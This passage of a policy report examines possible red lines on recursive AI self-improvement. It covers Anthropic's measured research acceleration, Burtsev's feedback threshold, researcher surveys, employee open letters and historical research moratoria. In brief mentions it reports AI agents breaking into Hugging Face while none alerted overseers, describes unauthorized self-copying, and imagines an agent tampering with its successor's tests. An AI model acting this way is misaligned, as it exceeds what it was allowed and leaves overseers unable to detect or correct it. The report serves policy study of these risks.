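The other difficulty is working out how much of the change AI caused. METR's central estimates are that the pace doubled and that AI caused 80% of the rise, which gives an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.7. But METR also thought the overall figure could be 1.3 or 3. If AI again caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.06 or 1.4, and the AI-attributable factor would be about 1.2 (1.3/1.06) or 2.1 (3/1.4). If the contributions multiply rather than add, the upper figure becomes 3^0.8, or about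 2.4. Either way, a line at 2 falls inside the range. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold.

*Iron Makes Iron* mentions two people who doubt the measurement itself, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Their objections were that the published evidence lacked rigour, partly because of Anthropic's redactions, and that spending on computing power had grown even faster than capabilities. The second objection may be compatible with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, was not the cause, because a company also uses computing power for experiments and for running its agents.

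A company's evidence about its own acceleration may be weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's next report, in August, understated the acceleration under way at the time. METR could say so only because Anthropic had also shown it the private version.

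### Share of the work, length of task and computing power

A limit could instead cap the share of research that AI leads, say at half. Anthropic put the figure at 26% in August. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might approach full automation by the end of that year. Outsiders have little to compare this with. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no systematic reporting by frontier developers of how much research they have automated, or of how far AI-generated ideas have improved their models.

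The share of tasks that AI leads also depends on how finely the work is divided. If AI leads 26 of 100 tasks and managers split each of the 74 that people lead into two, AI's share falls to 26 of 174, or 15%, although nobody's work has changed. Counting lines of code can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that the company's eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

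Outside testers can measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. They need access to the model but not to the company's records. A limit might forbid using a model in AI research once it can complete half of the research tasks that take a skilled person a working month, about 160 hours. Testers would then need tasks of that length, and people to complete them first to establish how long each one takes. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Even a good measurement would show only what the model can do, not how much a company uses it for AI research.

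Training compute is the easiest quantity to define precisely. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will need before it starts, and the chips it requires are large, expensive and hard to hide.

But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year, then three years after lawmakers set a limit, a company could stay just under it with a model that would originally have needed eight times the limit. AI research assistants are also meant to find such methods, so the better self-improvement works, the sooner a compute limit goes out of date. And if METR is right that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, someone who tracked only training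 compute would have missed the acceleration.

### When the loop feeds itself

None of these lines marks the point that worries people most, where improvements start to produce further improvements without end. The growth economists' condition for an intelligence explosion does, and a simplified version counts rounds of research instead of years. Suppose that researchers double an AI's ability to do research, and that the better AI finds *r* further doublings. Those lead to *r* × *r* more, and so on. The total number of doublings is

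1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is below 1, each round adds fewer doublings than the last, and the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5, the total is two doublings, including the original, so the AI ends up four times as capable. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more doublings than the last. With *r* at 1.2, ten rounds give 26 doublings, and the next round adds six more.

The loop sustains itself only when *r* is at least 1, but values below 1 can still be unsafe. At 0.9, the loop fades after ten doublings in total, which is a thousandfold improvement.

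Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper of September 2026 from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, breaks the feedback into parts that someone might measure. He defines a reproduction number, a name that recalls the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of that effect, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next model, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder as capability rises. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above 1 and dies away when *R* is below 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition, also with a threshold of 1.

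If *a* is 3, *σ* is 2 and half of the potential gain reaches the next model, *R* is 0.75 and improvements fade. If the company gets better at testing and adopting what its AI produces, so that 80% of the gain gets through, *R* rises to 1.2 and the loop sustains itself. A test of the model alone would not detect this change, because the model is no more capable than before.

Requiring human approval would not necessarily prevent this. Burtsev stresses that *χ* measures how well the development process passes gains on, not how autonomous the AI is. A laboratory with people at every step can have a high *χ* if they review good work quickly, while a highly autonomous one can have a low *χ* if most of its agents' work fails the tests.

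Rapid progress isn't a reliable sign that *R* has passed 1 either. In Burtsev's simplest model, extra money, staff or computing power speeds up progress without changing *R*, so a company can advance quickly with *R* below 1. It can also pass 1 with little visible change at first. However much research the company does, a small gain grows at a rate of at most ln(*R*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the time a gain takes to feed back into research. With *R* at 1.2 and *τ* at half a year, the gain needs at least 1.9 years to double. With *R* at 2, it could double in about six months. A waiting period lengthens *τ*, which slows the growth, but in this model it doesn't bring *R* below 1.

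Measuring each company separately could also miss a crossing. Burtsev extends his measure to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain the loop on its own, but across both, each unit would lead to 1.1 further units. Every company could then truthfully report that it was below the threshold while the industry was above it.

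The model makes strong assumptions. It puts research ability on a single scale, and its threshold applies to small gains made while the other quantities change slowly. It also assumes that progress within one research approach has a fixed ceiling, so *R* eventually falls below 1 again unless a breakthrough raises the ceiling. For his simulations, Burtsev used expert surveys to set the pace of progress without feedback. At that pace, AI with broad human-level competence arrives in 2050 and far stronger AI 72 years later. He chose the strength of the feedback himself because there are no data yet to estimate it from. With the strongest feedback he simulated, the 72 years shrink to less than half a year. With the weakest, *R* never reaches 1, but the far stronger AI still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. He presents these results as consequences of the numbers he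 chose, not as forecasts.

Nobody has published an estimate of *R* for a real company. Making one would require knowing how much each gain in AI research ability raised later productivity over several generations of models, apart from the effects of money, staff and luck. METR's assessment does not provide this, even though METR had more access than any other outsider has described.

### How the system is set up

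In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, looks at how developers configure a system. Jackson aims to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI and to identify the configurations that call for stronger safeguards.

Suppose an engineer in one laboratory asks a model in a chat window for ideas about training data, then tries some of them. In another laboratory, the same model can start training runs, edit the tests that judge the results and replace the model that it runs on. A test of ability would give the same score in both laboratories, even though only the second has nearly closed the loop. Sarma and colleagues write that permissions also matter for security, because research agents inside a laboratory have an insider's access to code, data and models. An attacker who took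 over one of these agents could subtly influence the systems that come after it.

An inspector can check an AI system's permissions more easily than its understanding. But engineers can change permissions in an afternoon, and a company could split them among several agents that could build a successor together but not alone. For example, one agent might write the training code, another run the tests, and a third install the new model.

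### Every line applied to Anthropic

The table applies all these lines to Anthropic as it stood in autumn 2026, because Anthropic has published more figures about its automated research than its rivals have. The limits for share of research and time horizon are examples chosen for this report, since no company or government has adopted them.

| Candidate line | What is known about Anthropic | Crossed? |
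|---|---|---|
| A person approves each self-improvement step | People supervise the work and approve the results | No, on the loose reading |
| The person also understands the step | No published measurement | Unknown |
| OpenAI's "High" level | Claude did in days an engineering job that once took a team months | Probably |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | Pace about 2 times the earlier rate, not 5 | No |
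| Google DeepMind's acceleration line | Pace about 2 times the earlier rate | Yes, if doubling is "substantial" |
| Google DeepMind's automation line | AI mostly assists people | No |
| Anthropic's own threshold | The company announced on 10 November that it had met it | Yes, for the company; no, for Mythos 5.2 |
| AI-attributable acceleration of 2 | About 1.7, but anything from 1.2 to 2.4 is plausible, depending on the method | Probably not |
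| AI leads half of the research | 26% in August | No |
| Time horizon of one working day | At least 16 hours | Yes |
| Time horizon of one working month | Beyond what METR can measure | Unknown |
| Training compute above 10^25 operations | No official figure, but almost certainly more | Yes |
| Feedback above 1 (*r* or *R*) | No estimate | Unknown |

So Anthropic had crossed some lines and not others, and anyone who already had an opinion about the company could find a line to support it. The clearest lines are mostly the least direct measures of danger. A regulator can count computing operations, for example, but the count tracks the loss of control that people fear only as long as more computing power is the main route to more dangerous models. New methods weaken that connection, and a company subject to the limit has a strong incentive to look for them. A limit on AI's share of the work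 also becomes a worse measure of danger once managers learn to divide tasks differently.

A vague line such as "meaningful human control" has the opposite fault. It will still describe what people want to keep when training methods have changed completely, but two honest inspectors could spend a week in the same laboratory and disagree about whether the laboratory still had such control. A company that wanted to continue would side with the more lenient inspector, and a court would have little ground for overruling the company.

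One way around this is to use a precise number to trigger an inspection, then have people judge the case by a vaguer standard. OpenAI's September 2026 proposals include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would prompt an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). OpenAI said this was not meant as a system for licensing or approving models, so a bad review would not by itself stop anything.

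In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also propose thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI down would outweigh the drawbacks. Their proposal avoids punishing a company heavily for crossing a line that may be in the wrong place, but it doesn't set a hard limit.

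### Lines on what AI does without permission

Rules about an AI system's behaviour avoid some of these measurement problems. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a council on AI helped write, gives three conditions for an enforceable line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a violation should do severe harm that nearly everyone considers unacceptable, and the line should apply in the same way in all places, times and circumstances. Russell and his co-authors admit that several of their own examples do not fully meet these conditions. One is the rule against giving advice on weapons of mass destruction, because whether advice is useful depends on what the person asking already knows.

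Their line against breaking into computer systems works much better. The owner of a computer either gave permission or did not, and most people object to a break-in no matter who commits it. OpenAI's agents crossed this line when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It is less clear whether they also crossed the Beijing scientists' line on cyberattacks, which covers only attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, because someone would first have to assess the damage.

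Even if a line is clear, someone has to notice when it is crossed. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes an incident in which none of the more than 1,200 agents alerted a researcher, and the developer detected nothing until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

Self-replication is hard to define because some copying is ordinary. An agent might start fifty copies of its own model to divide up a large job, and the user may well have wanted that. People fear that an agent will copy its model to a stranger's server so that its developer can't switch it off. Russell and his co-authors forbid "autonomously" making copies in one place and speak of "unauthorized" copying in another. "Unauthorized" is the better word, but it makes the rule depend on how carefully someone wrote the agent's permissions. An agent with general permission to use a company's machines can make a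 copy that nobody asked for but that its permissions allow.

A line against doubling the pace of AI research fails at least two of the three conditions. Many people welcome faster research, and because companies start from different paces, the same rate of progress could be a violation at one company and acceptable at another. Full RSI is closer to obviously unacceptable. OpenAI opposes it until safe conditions exist. Anthropic said in its filing that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Sarma and colleagues found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

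Full RSI still fails the condition of clarity, because companies can disagree about how much human involvement can remain before it no longer counts as full. A rule on authorisation could partly address this by forbidding any AI system to change the training code, the tests or its own permissions unless a named person had authorised that change beforehand. The rule could be the same for every company, and logs could show a violation if the agents could not alter them. It would cover an agent that tampered with its successor's tests, but not a company whose staff authorised every change without reading it.

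## What AI researchers say about limits on their own work

Many people who build AI systems say that automating their own research is dangerous, and most of them carry on doing it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such researchers think, based on interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025.

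### The 25 interviewees

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed, and 25 agreed. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations. Some of the contacts came from MATS, a Berkeley training programme in AI safety that also funded the study. The interviewers looked for sceptics and asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. But people who already worry about self-improving AI are probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it, and the views of the other 157 are unknown.

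Of the 25 participants, seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Five of the academics were doctoral students, so the paper's phrase "leading researchers" is generous. They all spoke before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude leads.

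Field labelled the recurring themes in the transcripts alone. Nobody repeated the work independently, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed with him. For the charts that sort people into camps, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and asked it to classify the speaker's position and pick out supporting quotations. Claude could answer that the position was unclear.

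### Twenty or fourteen

In the study's best-known result, 20 of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field repeated the number in an August 2026 post for general readers. Bodkin and colleagues cite the same study but report that 14 saw a serious or primary risk. They took that count from a chart that sorts all 25 interviewees into minimal concern, serious risk and primary AI risk.

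The two numbers can't be counts of the same thing. If 14 of the 25 people saw a serious or primary risk, 11 had minimal concern, but a count of 20 leaves at most five. Field and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 20. Most likely, it comes from Field's own reading of the transcripts and the chart from Claude's. The summary also seems to use a looser count than the chart on another question. According to the summary, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the strongest research systems for internal use. In the chart, only half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to do so, and several others gave mixed answers.

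A majority was worried on either count, but the two figures, 56% and 80%, are far apart, and both come from a small, non-random sample. The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. In 18 interviews, people worried that automated research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner, and in 17 they worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. These worries don't require an intelligence explosion. Sixteen interviewees expressed some doubt that growth would be explosive, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

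### Doubts about red lines

The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments". This is looser than a hard limit, because a big response could be an inspection rather than a halt. Only 19 of the 25 interviewees expressed a clear enough view to appear in the chart on red lines. Those 19 were divided, and even supporters saw difficulties.

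One difficulty was specifying the limits. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger it should prevent. Vague wording causes trouble too. Another interviewee said a loose definition might cover compiler optimisation, an ordinary process in which one program makes another run faster.

People also worried about verification. A researcher at a frontier developer called it "a nightmare" to make companies prove that they were following such rules. Some thought that enforcement would take authoritarian control or more surveillance than anyone could justify. Someone could object to what enforcement would require and still agree that the forbidden step is dangerous.

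The interviewees also disagreed about timing. A former frontier researcher said that a limit set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless. A current frontier researcher thought that companies might automate AI research and find it "not that big of a deal", in which case an earlier ban would look silly. By late 2026 no company had said that it had fully automated its AI research, so this prediction could not yet be checked.

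Another former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Several sceptics preferred transparency. One, at a nonprofit, wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that outsiders could see what was happening and decide what to do as events unfolded. Others suggested reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more information about internal deployment. If companies keep their strongest research systems to themselves, as many interviewees expected, outsiders will have few other sources of information.

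Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favoured transparency. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) says they all agreed on prioritising greater visibility and more government capacity to forecast AI progress and build safeguards. But only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. A person can want both, so the study doesn't show that most participants would accept reports instead of limits, and reports can't stop any research unless someone has the power to act on them.

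### Why academics say less

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path from existing methods to automated AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of teaching a model which ideas are worth pursuing. The interviewees offered three explanations for the difference: people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, people at those companies have watched earlier objections fail, and companies that need investors have a reason to exaggerate.

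The two groups also differ in how freely they can discuss the subject. Every interviewee at a frontier developer said that people there regularly discussed self-improvement and that their employer encouraged this. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised it in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier developer thought academics feared losing funding over it. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

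Silence among academics is weak evidence that they think limits are unnecessary. Some may have considered the danger and dismissed it, while others have never thought about it or keep quiet to protect their careers. Concern among company staff is also hard to interpret. They see more of the evidence than academics do, but they work where talk of imminent breakthroughs is normal and helps to raise money.

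In Live Science's October 2026 article *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London called the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He argued that a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The same article describes a September paper in which researchers in China consider what it would take to develop "the last AI built by humans". A year earlier, a professor from China had told Field that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money. One paper doesn't prove that opinion there has changed, but at least some researchers in China are now interested in recursive self-improvement.

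### A survey of 103 researchers

Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed a larger group of 103 people online from 1 to 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred to keep the current pace.

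In total, about 55% favoured slowing down or stopping for a time. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even for a random sample, so the true share could be somewhat below half. The 15.7% who wanted a halt were about 16 people. Many more respondents supported a slowdown than a halt, and those who wanted a temporary halt did not necessarily want a permanent ban.

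Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% of survey respondents thought recursive self-improvement already existed. The survey described it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Some respondents may have had in mind the AI-assisted research that companies already do. The survey also found that 30.4% considered it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third considered it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These views are compatible, and someone who holds both has a reason to prefer a delay to a permanent ban.

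### What company employees signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and later had 1,386. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signers wrote that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

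The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for the means to slow AI development later. Its signatories did not promise to slow down, and it set no threshold at which anyone would have to. This helped it attract so many names. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording because people could sign whether or not they thought the time to act had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it at once and would not open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

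The signers' comments show that people with very different views accepted the same wording. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who signed as viemccoy was not in favour of stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. In November he argued in Hyperdimensional for laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, and warned against policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. He would therefore support a rule against full RSI but oppose many limits on partial RSI.

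Andrew Trask estimated, in figures thezvi reproduced, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed may be considerably higher. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees weren't defying them by signing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the letter's language. Even so, some employees were cautious. A copy of the launch-day list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter therefore withheld their names,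 although the list doesn't give their reasons.

Companies may also have a commercial motive for supporting limits. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has suggested that the leading laboratories may want rules that burden smaller competitors, TimesLIVE reported. Employees who own shares in those laboratories could benefit from such rules too. Their warnings could still be true, but support for industry-wide limits is better evidence of concern when the supporter stands to lose from them.

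The October 2025 statement on superintelligence made a stronger demand, calling for a prohibition. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatures. With that many names, most signers can hardly have been AI researchers, so a prohibition would not have interrupted their work. Two letters from 2023 show a similar pattern. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a call to pause the training of the largest models, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader to sign. Company leaders were more willing to sign the other letter, which warned of extinction but called for no restrictions.

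### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays an interview with The Wall Street Journal, says that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

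Coxon also tried to explain why his former colleagues carried on. In the thread translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions, and thought that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he accepted that his departure would not slow the race.

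Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, replied in public that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal judgement for which he gave no calculation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he added that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence pursue what people intend. The longer version in @IT includes his view that Anthropic was doing its best.

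Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but acted differently, so a researcher's estimate of the risk is not enough to predict whether they will stop. Coxon helped make models more capable, while Hubinger studies how to make them safe. A safety researcher can reasonably think that leaving would make matters worse, but that argument is weaker for someone whose job is to make the next model more capable. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that he used to wish big training gains were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder, which suggests he is still looking for them.

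The signatures on the July letter don't show which researchers would stop their own work, or when. A researcher who would stop tomorrow if every laboratory did, but sees no point in stopping alone, could sign the letter and go back to work without contradiction. So could a researcher who would never stop but likes the idea of being able to. A limit would need the cooperation of both. The interviews don't distinguish them either, because Field and colleagues didn't ask, in any of their 14 core questions, whether interviewees would give up their own work, or on what conditions. Field has since proposed that the US government run regular anonymous interviews with researchers at the top companies, and those would be a good place to ask.

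## How other sciences have forbidden or paused their own research

Physicists and biologists have had to decide several times since 1939 whether to hold back their own work. Their choices are better evidence than surveys and open letters of how researchers behave when a limit requires them to give something up. But there are few such cases. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, called suspensions of biomedical research almost unheard of and knew of only one earlier example in the United States.

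### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In 1935 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in England, urged colleagues to share dangerous nuclear results only among trusted laboratories. He feared a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks apart sets off others. Leading British physicists thought a chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind then. In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released two or more new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb.

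Szilard, who had moved to New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in Paris. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss such results privately and publish nothing if neutrons turned out to be released. By the end of March, he and his friends had a detailed plan, which Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs from private papers and interviews. Physicists would keep experimenting and would send their papers to journals as usual, so that they could later prove who had found what first. The journals would delay printing, and copies would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

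Several physicists went along with the plan despite their doubts. Enrico Fermi, who led the fission work at Columbia University, believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay his group's papers. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results secret but agreed to try. Two prominent British physicists also promised their support.

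Joliot's group refused in early April, for several reasons, according to Weart. They believed in open science and expected a bomb to be many years away. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one whose only visible backers were two refugees. They also needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. A press report had wrongly suggested that an American laboratory had already announced their main result, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, mentions only the early publication of one American letter as Joliot's apparent reason.

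The plan had no sanctions, and one refusal ended it. On 22 April 1939 the French group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries started official research programmes.

A second attempt succeeded in the United States in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that journal editors send him any fission paper they were unsure about printing. (Smyth dates the proposal to April and Weart to around the beginning of June.) A subcommittee of six read the papers and told the editors which to withhold. Smyth stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary. It was still nominally in effect in June 1945.

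The researchers and the subject were largely the same as in 1939, but the war had changed the circumstances, and editors could now hold back papers. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, so a physicist who wanted to publish anyway had few other places to do it. Breit also expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, which protected their authors' claims to priority. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations.

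The secrecy probably hindered German reactor research. To sustain a chain reaction, a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few, and Fermi withheld the figure under protest. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned it and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. One important result was still published in June 1940, when two Berkeley physicists described the first step towards making plutonium without noticing that it was relevant to fission.

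The fission case has a serious drawback as a model for limiting AI research, since nobody gave up any experiments. The physicists kept their results from an enemy and then helped build the bomb. If AI companies agreed to the same kind of limit, the work would continue and outsiders would find it harder to learn how far self-improvement had gone.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1980

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dropped the experiment after a colleague called to object. As the technique spread, participants at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy asked Berg for help.

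In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg and ten others asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile work might never happen. They asked scientists to carefully weigh plans for joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but not to defer them.

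This voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months. No breach of it is known, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 for the US bioethics commission, which was then considering human cloning. In February 1975 about 150 people, 16 of them reporters, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift the moratorium. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most of the work should resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. A few experiments stayed off limits, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes and those that grew more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

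The participants also thought that using bacteria bred to barely survive outside a laboratory could cut the danger by many orders of magnitude. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, included this safeguard in its 1976 guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels for the bacteria themselves. At the middle level for bacteria, only one in 100 million should survive outside.

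Cook-Deegan thinks researchers complied at first because they feared an accident, and later because they saw that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. Congress was considering two bills on the subject in March 1977, and fourteen more followed within a few years, but none became law. NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants, but privately funded laboratories also followed them voluntarily.

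The known breaches happened after the moratorium, when the guidelines were in force. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene with a tool that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. At first he did not know that approval and certification were different. He learned in February that the tool was not certified, confirmed in early March that the experiment had worked, and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified tool that was technically worse and less safe. His superiors announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, and a reporter for *Science* revealed it in September. The university and NIH took no further action.

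Martin Cline, a physician at UCLA, deliberately broke the rules in July 1980 when he put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without permission from his university or NIH. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the report of the investigation to new proposals. NIH withheld $162,283 in funding, according to the federal Departmental Appeals Board's decision in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). Cook-Deegan considers the damage to Cline's reputation fitting, because the hope of fame had probably tempted Cline.

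NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years as experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The moratorium therefore provides little evidence about whether scientists would have continued to hold back if the danger had been large and the rewards had kept growing.

### Bird flu research and the American funding bans

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. On 20 January 2012, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) announced a voluntary 60-day halt. The letter's 39 signatories included both team leaders.

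The pause covered work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, as well as experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to Asia Research News' *Flu researchers pause for thought*. The signatories wrote that governments needed time to find solutions and that scientists needed to explain the benefits of the research. They were under heavy criticism, and some had to stop their own experiments, but they would also be the ones to decide when to start again.

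The 60-day pause lasted a year, and no breach came to light. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met the conditions for safe work. Those countries disagreed on the conditions. Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level, while Canada required the highest. The signatories declared the pause over in January 2013. American laboratories still had to wait because the US government had not yet decided which research it would fund, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*.

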